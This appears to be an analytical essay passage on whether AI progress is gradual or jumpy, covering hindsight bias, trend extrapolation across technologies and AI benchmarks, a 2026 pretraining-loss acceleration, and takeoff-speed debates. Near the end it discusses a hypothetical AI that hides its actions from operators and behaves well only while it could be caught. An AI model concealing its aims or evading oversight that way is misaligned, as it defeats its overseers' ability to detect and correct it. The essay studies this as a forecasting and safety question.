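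Memory can shift in the same way. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, another group of students estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, if they thought an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A prediction written down beforehand is therefore much better evidence than an expert's later memory of what they predicted.

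Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a database of replications. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

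Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto from 2024. This may not be separate evidence, because both studies looked for a link with symptoms of depression and their main results are worded almost identically.

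Surprising outcomes do not always come to seem inevitable either. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, a 2021 study, participants' memories of their expectations moved towards the outcome, as usual. But they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. A person can therefore misremember an old forecast as more accurate than it was and still describe the event as a surprise. The experiments give good reason to be cautious about hindsight bias, but they can't show how much it affects a researcher working from performance data.

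### Fixing the test in advance

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

A researcher can use performance data to reduce both distortions by taking a metric that people already used before the event, setting a cut-off date, and choosing a curve using only the values known by then. The researcher then extrapolates the curve and compares the forecast with what happened. Including the early values helps counter the impression that the technology came from nowhere, and fixing the metric, date and curve before the comparison prevents a search for whichever graph looks smoothest.

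Even a forecast made in advance can miss because it used the wrong curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a 2005 forecast by Theodore Modis, who fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. That looks like a dramatic break from Modis's curve because he assumed growth would stop too early. A large miss is stronger evidence of a discontinuity when every other curve that seemed reasonable beforehand also misses.

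The cut-off date matters too. The fusion forecasts below are new calculations from NIF's record yields that assume exponential growth. The first uses the growth rate from 2013 to 2019, and the second the rate from 2013 to August 2021.

| Case | Cut-off | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | December 2018 | Hard-target average of about 85 in 2022 | About 85 in 2020 |
| Fusion | End of 2020 | 0.1 MJ in December 2022 | 3.15 MJ |
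| Fusion | End of 2021 | 2.7 MJ in December 2022 | 3.15 MJ |
| Explosives | 1942 | About twice the strength of TNT in 1945 | 4,500 times |

The protein case comes closest to a proper test, because CASP's scores were long established and AlQuraishi published his forecast two years before AlphaFold 2. But his trend included the first AlphaFold, and an earlier cut-off would have put AlphaFold 2 further ahead of the trend.

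Fusion gain was also in use well beforehand, since the National Academy of Sciences had defined ignition as a gain above 1 in 1997. Yield stands in for gain here because NIF's laser energy changed little. The December 2022 shot was about 17 years ahead of a forecast from the trend up to the end of 2020, but only about three months ahead of a forecast from the trend a year later. Both forecasts are fair, but the second includes the leap of August 2021. The triple product was an equally established metric, and the August shot did not set a record on it.

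Energy per weight of explosive may well fail the first step. Chemists compared the strength of explosives, and Soddy had compared radioactive elements with other matter by weight. But AI Impacts assembled the long trend decades after the bomb, and there is no sign that anyone before 1945 was extrapolating it. The choice of metric therefore partly reflects hindsight, although no reasonable curve through the chemical explosives known in 1942 would have come anywhere near the bomb.

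## Supposed jumps in AI's own record

AI suits this kind of test because its contests and benchmarks fix the metric before anyone knows the result. But the records are short, and some of the most celebrated results have very few earlier scores to compare with.

### Image recognition, chess and Go

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program gets five guesses per photograph, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), reports an error rate of 15.3 per cent for AlexNet, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Many people date the deep learning boom from this result.

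The contest had begun only two years before AlexNet. The winners' error rate fell 2.4 points, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. At that pace, the further 10.5-point fall that AlexNet achieved in one year would have taken more than four, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. If progress is measured by the percentage reduction in the error rate instead of by points, it was about five years ahead. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also finds no discontinuity of ten years or more.

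The single interval from 2010 to 2011 is very little evidence for a trend. If the error rate had been falling by less than a point a year, AlexNet would have been a moderate discontinuity. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older methods may have been stalling. The pace of progress changed more clearly after AlexNet. The winning error rate halved about every 17 months, reaching 3.6 per cent by 2015. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, each halving would have taken nearly eight years.

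Chess has a much longer record. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Swedish Computer Chess Association's list, the best program's rating rose from roughly 1,600 in 1984 to roughly 3,500 in 2018, or about 55 points a year. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in that period equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

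The public remembers May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, fifteen months after losing to him. Deep Blue ran on special hardware and is not on the Swedish list, but the list shows how a steady rise can produce such a reversal. At 55 points a year, a program goes from 200 points below a champion to 200 above in about seven years, and its expected score rises from 24 to 76 per cent. This gradual change looks like a single event because a match has only one winner.

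Progress in Go was closer to a jump. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated several programs on one Elo scale. GNU Go, typical of the best programs before about 2006, scored about 430. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs in 2015, scored about 1,930. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 scored about 3,140.

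Crazy Stone was rated about 1,500 points higher than GNU Go had been nine years earlier. At that rate of improvement, AlphaGo was about seven years ahead of trend, and the stronger version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, later rated at about 3,740, was about ten years ahead. These are rough new estimates from a handful of programs. They agree fairly well with a forecast by Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* in 2014, two years before Lee's defeat, that a program might beat a top player in about ten years.

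Hardware explains some of AlphaGo's lead. The October version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, while a version on a single machine scored about 2,890, six years ahead of trend. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued that the result was not far out of line given DeepMind's computing power and effort. As with AlphaFold 2, the jump came from one well-funded team and was near the boundary for a moderate discontinuity.

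### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Language models learn to predict text and acquire other skills in the process. The dispute about them has been over whether these skills jump as models get larger, rather than from one date to the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of its examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) could do almost no arithmetic, but performance rose sharply at that size. Extrapolating from the smaller versions would not have predicted the improvement.

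Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities that looked emergent. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. With partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance rose smoothly with model size.

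Suppose, for example, that a new model appears each year and must give an answer ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If errors are independent, its chance of a perfect answer is its chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power.

| Year | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
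| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by ten points every year. But an analyst who saw only the last column and fitted a straight line to its first four years would put the fifth model nearly seven years ahead of trend. An exponential fit would put the same model slightly behind trend.

A nearly correct sum is useless to someone who needs the correct one, so the all-or-nothing score often measures what matters. The practical question is whether anyone can predict where that score will rise steeply.

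Later findings are mixed. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve that weaker models' results help forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. The method worked for models trained with up to about four times the computing power of those they had.

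Scoring does not explain every case, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text passed a certain point. The pattern persisted with graded scores.

### The acceleration in pretraining loss

That general ability has a standard measure, pretraining loss, and in late 2026 it supplied the most striking evidence yet of an acceleration in AI. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity. They give the model text it has not seen, note the probability p it assigned to each token that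 actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that developers should use the metric to inform shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

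These small differences in loss compound over many tokens. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent. Over 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the true text a probability about three million times as high.

Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. These rates come from two straight lines that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted to data on OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, excluding an unreleased internal model.

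On these figures, the acceleration is a change in growth rate, and no single step is large enough to be a discontinuity. In the nine months to mid-November, the second line fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The models were then between four and five years ahead of trend. If both rates continued, the lead would reach ten years in about October 2027.

The old rate is also a doubtful baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore brought loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached.

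Progress before GPT-4 was faster. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released at most a year apart. Even if the gap was a full year, the same pace would have brought loss down to 0.76 by early 2025. That pace comes from only one interval, but by that standard the 2026 models were late, much as NIF's record gain was by the standard of the 1990s.

### Why did loss start falling faster?

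The three main candidate explanations are a backlog of improvements, help from AI, and an error in measurement. More computing power alone is not an obvious explanation, because under the standard scaling laws each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. Cotra and Denain note that one would therefore expect progress to slow.

The LessWrong user gw favours the first, arguing in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, it then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. If gw is right, the fast stretch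 should end once that backlog of research is used up, and in a longer record it would look more like a delayed step.

If AI is speeding up the research itself, the faster rate should continue. OpenAI's own figures give this some support. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The score doubled, but it is capped at 100 per cent, and failures fell by only 30 per cent, from 77 to 54 in every hundred tasks. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Two readings seven months apart can't show whether the rise was speeding up. Most of the rise came after loss had begun to fall faster, so it can't be evidence of what started that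 acceleration.

Measurement problems probably explain some of the shape. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have raised the loss per token and hidden real progress in the flat years after GPT-4. This change would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

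The backlog is the best explanation so far because it accounts for both the flat years and the timing of the bend. AI's contribution could also be growing, but nine months of data is too little to separate the two effects.

### What the loss curve leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and are rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Loss did not capture this improvement, just as the triple product did not capture the August 2021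 fusion shot.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used downloadable models to try to measure how much progress in capability is not reflected in loss. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, even making loss improve seven times faster would make overall capability improve much less than seven times faster, unless the rest of training accelerated too.

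### Composite scores and task length

The index that Lorica cites comes from the research group Epoch AI and combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On its current version, GPT-4o scores 129 and o3 scores 147. From March 2023 to February 2025, the best score among ordinary language models rose by 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score rose by 14 points a year after that.

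Reasoning models also brought a small step. Epoch AI's fitted line for them starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above its line for ordinary models, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record score of 162.5. That score was about three years ahead of the earlier trend, according to a new calculation from the fitted lines.

The index shows no bend in 2026 comparable to the one in loss. One straight line fits the records from September 2024 to June 2026 well. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August, when the data end, and the record was then two points below the line. A later acceleration remains possible, because the data include no GPT-6 models, which had the lowest losses of OpenAI's released models.

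A composite index can also hide which abilities are improving. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined four measures and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have focused on work under such limits.

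Different companies also sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread with later additions, argues that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The rate of improvement in the industry's best scores therefore did not double twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning.

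METR reached a different view after examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right.

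The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. This combination is harder to rule out than a jump alone, which METR had rejected.

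METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's revised tests of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

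This lead is small in years but large in practice. After three years of doubling every 4.3 months, models would handle tasks about nine times as long as the older trend predicted, but would be less than two years ahead of it. A model would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 70 working years to get ten years ahead in one step. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits ships and explosives, but almost no conceivable improvement would reach it on a trend this fast. A finding of "no discontinuity" is therefore much less reassuring for AI than for a technology that doubles every century.

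*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. This makes researchers more likely to miss a future change of pace, or to mistake a change in the tests for one.

Users can notice a sudden difference even when progress follows a smooth trend. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had improved incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line", after which they could solve many harder coding problems. Both models were slightly below the trend for the best models on Epoch AI's index. Willison was describing a threshold in how useful AI is for coding, which a general index need not show.

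### Famous proofs and graded scores

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest candidates for a sudden breakthrough in AI. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That month OpenAI also released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026).

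A list of solved problems counts only complete proofs, so a model that gets 90 per cent of the way to proving the Riemann hypothesis looks the same on it as a model that makes no progress. For decades AI solved almost no famous problems, so almost any success is far ahead of the trend.

The underlying ability to find proofs can improve much more gradually. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a correct proof in a single attempt, and a company runs 10,000 independent attempts. A proof checker, software that verifies each logical step, discards the failures. The chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent. If the next model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and after another tenfold improvement success is almost certain. A problem that no earlier model had solved would be solved within two generations, even though each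 new model improved by the same factor.

Scores on graded mathematics tests had been rising for at least two years before the famous proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 in 2025. Scores rose faster on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished research-level problems. The best models solved fewer than 2 per cent when it appeared in November 2024, and GPT-5.2 solved about 40 per cent of its three easier tiers in December 2025. Epoch AI also found that progress on a mathematics index, among other measures, sped up when reasoning models arrived.

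So the proofs followed a fast and visible rise in mathematical ability, and at least part of their suddenness comes from counting only complete successes. But these tests are too recent to supply a long trend, their scores have a maximum, and they use problems whose answers somebody already knows. An observer in 2025 could have inferred from them that AI was approaching research mathematics, but not that it would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Specific achievements are also hard to predict from loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

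It is also possible that mathematical ability did speed up in 2026. The model that began producing groundbreaking results came during the rapid fall in loss, and the contest scores were by then too close to their maximum to show much further acceleration. Only a graded record with no maximum score could settle this, and few exist in mathematics.

One supposed jump is in the record for the highest known rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions (whole numbers or fractions) are. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

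The size of this advance depends on the starting date. The record was at least 12 in 1982, 24 in 2000, 28 in 2006 and 29 in August 2024. The following new calculation assumes a straight-line trend up to 2024:

| Start of trend | Average gain per year | Years ahead in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 2000 | 0.21 | 12 |
| 2006 | 0.06 | 52 |

The largest figure comes almost entirely from the long pause after 2006, when the record rose by only one in 18 years. The advance is not a discontinuity against the trend since 1982. It also required no new basic method, since AI made a known kind of search more productive. The record moved by three places in the same months that famous conjectures were settled outright. Each place may be harder to gain than the last, so this comparison could understate the advance, but it suggests that AI's progress in mathematics was less uniform in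 2026 than the list of solved problems implies.

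## What the record implies for warning signs of AI jumps

People often use the history of technology to predict AI's "takeoff", the transition from today's systems to ones far more capable than people. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris (2022) argues that in a slow takeoff, many of the problems of controlling AI will already have appeared in weaker, less dangerous systems. In a fast takeoff, he argues, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote.

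The record of past technologies seems to favour the slow version. Step by step, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Large jumps in technology are rare.
2. AI will develop much as earlier technologies did.
3. The metrics that researchers track capture the abilities that matter.
4. If those metrics rise smoothly, people have time to react.
5. So AI is unlikely to become dangerous abruptly and without warning.

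History provides good evidence that large jumps are rare, but very little that smooth progress leaves time to react.

### The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by past standards.

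Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. Investors also have a reason not to wait, because anyone who could raise a large sum for a system that could take over the world could have made enormous profits by spending half as much on a weaker system six months earlier.

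In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano added that jumps become rarer as a technology turns into an industry. He attributed AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. He expects progress to become less jumpy as more money and people enter AI.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes gradual progress a working assumption of Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It cites AI Impacts' conclusion that the base rate for a jump in AI is fairly low and that the arguments for treating AI as an exception are not compelling, though AI Impacts does not consider the matter settled.

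They assume that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI took over AI research, abilities might leap within months, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have leapt too. The assumption also allows for surprises, as long as they are rare enough to deal with, each affects only a narrow ability, and models do not go from complete inability to reliable success in one step.

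One reason to expect this is that researchers in a heavily funded field divide the work into many subproblems. Suppose general ability is the average of 25 skills, and the yearly gain in each has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the skills vary independently, the yearly gain in the average has a standard deviation of only 10 / √25 = 2 points. If the subproblems depend on each other, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks.

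Shah and colleagues also cite tests of predicting large models' performance from smaller ones. In one, researchers extrapolated broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, they predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance level to more than 90 per cent in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, each involved an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more.

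Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for future jumps, but they expect thresholds in AI to have little effect, because other technologies have thresholds too and still rarely jump. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step improves its answers only if the model is large enough. That threshold is the size at which step-by-step prompting overtakes the old technique, and scores with step-by-step prompting rise smoothly.

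This reply works for step-by-step reasoning because researchers could try the technique on models of any size and watch it catch up. It works less well when a threshold keeps a fast-improving method from competing at all, as the width of the Atlantic did with aeroplanes. It also works less well for bottlenecks, because progress elsewhere has little visible effect while a bottleneck lasts but can accumulate and appear all at once when the bottleneck goes.

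### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that people will not recognise the approach of AGI even if there are signs of it. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not report the smoke. In follow-up experiments, students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

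Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what each sign means. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but when it sounds, everyone learns at once that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

His historical examples are experts who were close to a breakthrough and did not know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he produced one three years later.

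Fermi's impression was a poor guide even though he was an expert, but within weeks physicists in New York, including his own group, detected the neutrons from fission. That cheap experiment gave physicists more than six years' notice of the bomb. Most other people had no notice, because the Manhattan Project was secret. Yudkowsky observed that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. This fits the case well, and it also applies to AI companies that keep their strongest models and results private.

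Expert surveys are not a reliable warning sign either. The essay cites a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Some estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 44 years. Others answered almost the same question about every occupation, and their forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky also argued against the idea that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. He pointed out that an almost critical pile of uranium, which existed shortly before Fermi's first critical one, produced far less power. Similarly, chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but have not made it even part of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee comparison in his 2018 essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness,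 whereas AI developers will be trying to make AI useful. During the debate, he complained that Yudkowsky cited past surprises as support for his view without having said beforehand what it predicted.

Protein structure prediction supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point about precursors. The first AlphaFold had many of the ingredients of AlphaFold 2, but almost no predictions for hard targets were accurate enough to help crystallographers until AlphaFold 2 appeared. In chess, by contrast, each slightly better program won slightly more games. Christiano's argument is stronger for tasks like chess, where a somewhat worse system is still somewhat useful, than for tasks where anything below a certain standard is nearly worthless.

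### Does AI belong with past technologies?

About 1.4 per cent of the data points in AI Impacts' survey were large robust discontinuities. A reader commenting on the 2021 discussion *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* pointed out that a jump at one particular stage, such as the arrival of AGI, should be less likely than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

Jumps are rare, but AI has many abilities that could jump. If each of 100 abilities had an independent 1 per cent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 63 per cent. The rarity of jumps is therefore stronger evidence against all abilities jumping at once than against a jump in one of them, such as computer hacking. A jump also doesn't have to equal a century of progress to be dangerous. If an ability is doubling every few months, two years of progress at once could be enough.

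Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, took part in the same discussion. His initial estimate was about a 5 per cent chance that AI would make a huge leap when it reached human level, and he said he would raise it if AGI involved something comparable to "entirely new physics". Christiano expected AI to resemble computers, solar panels and aircraft. Yudkowsky compared it to nuclear weapons and the evolution of human intelligence, among other things.

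Fission shows what kind of evidence would justify setting the base rate aside. Physicists had measured the energy in atomic nuclei decades before anyone could release it, so they knew a working bomb would be far stronger than TNT. Nobody has measured a comparable store of unused intelligence. Computing power may be the closest equivalent. Yudkowsky suggested that once somebody finds a design that scales well, a company could immediately run it on a hundred times as many chips. The size of such a jump would depend partly on the amount of available hardware, which outsiders can estimate.

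Another reader argued that the first atomic bombs worked so well because the theory came first, which let physicists calculate a good design. Thomas Savery built his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of its efficiency, and early engines were very wasteful. AI looks more like steam in this respect, since engineers often find out what a model can do only after training it. Without a theory to guide design, first versions are more likely to be weak, but jumps are also harder to predict.

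AI differs from steam engines and bombs because it can help to improve itself. Shah and colleagues describe this with a simple economic model in which AI does all the research on its own software and the stock of computers stays fixed:

r = λ / β

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the last, so growth keeps accelerating. For computer chess, researchers estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other fields are above 1, but not by a statistically reliable margin.

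The value r = 1 is therefore a threshold like k = 1 in a nuclear chain reaction, but crossing it need not look like an explosion. The figures below are a new calculation from the model, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
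| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 years |

The bomb explodes because k is above 1 and because neutrons multiply in millionths of a second. If the first doubling of AI's efficiency took a month instead of a year, the time in the bottom row would fall from six years to six months. The model leaves out the experiments that AI research needs, which would slow progress, and the growth in computer hardware, which would speed it up.

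### Smooth progress with abrupt consequences

Even if AI's abilities improve gradually, the metrics people watch may not show how close those abilities are to causing harm. The fusion triple product did not capture NIF's leap in August 2021, and pretraining loss does not measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues concede that looking for smooth metrics can be a form of hindsight bias, since researchers tend to find them only after an ability has appeared. People often care about whether a model completes the whole task, and a smoother score may not predict when it will.

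World output is a particularly late signal. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. In a new example with invented numbers, the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of world output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | Growth of the whole economy that year |
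|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 38% | 37% |
| 7 | 64% | 78% |
| 8 | 84% | 129% |

The economy's growth rate rises from 5 to 129 per cent in five years, even though AI's growth rate stays constant. This barely counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the first four-year doubling ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. Anyone watching AI's part of the economy would have seen from the first year that the change was coming.

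Yudkowsky thinks economic output might give no warning. In 2021 he argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of much of the economy, so a dangerous system could arrive before weaker systems had much effect on growth.

Behaviour can also change abruptly when ability does not. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI with hostile aims can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A slightly better version that can hide everything no longer has that reason. If an AI had such aims and could judge its chances of being caught, as the example assumes, a smooth rise in its ability to conceal things would give a false sense of safety.

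### How much time smooth growth leaves

The length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every 4.3 months, compared with about every seven months over the longer run. If governments need three years to design, pass and enforce a safety law, task length would grow about 35-fold in that time at the slower rate and 330-fold at the faster one. If models became dangerous when they could complete a month's work, governments would have to start when models could complete about five hours of work at the slower rate, or half an hour at the faster one.

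An observer can therefore predict the trend perfectly and still struggle to persuade anyone to act. At half an hour, the danger is still hypothetical, and the evidence for it is the disputable kind that Yudkowsky compares to smoke.

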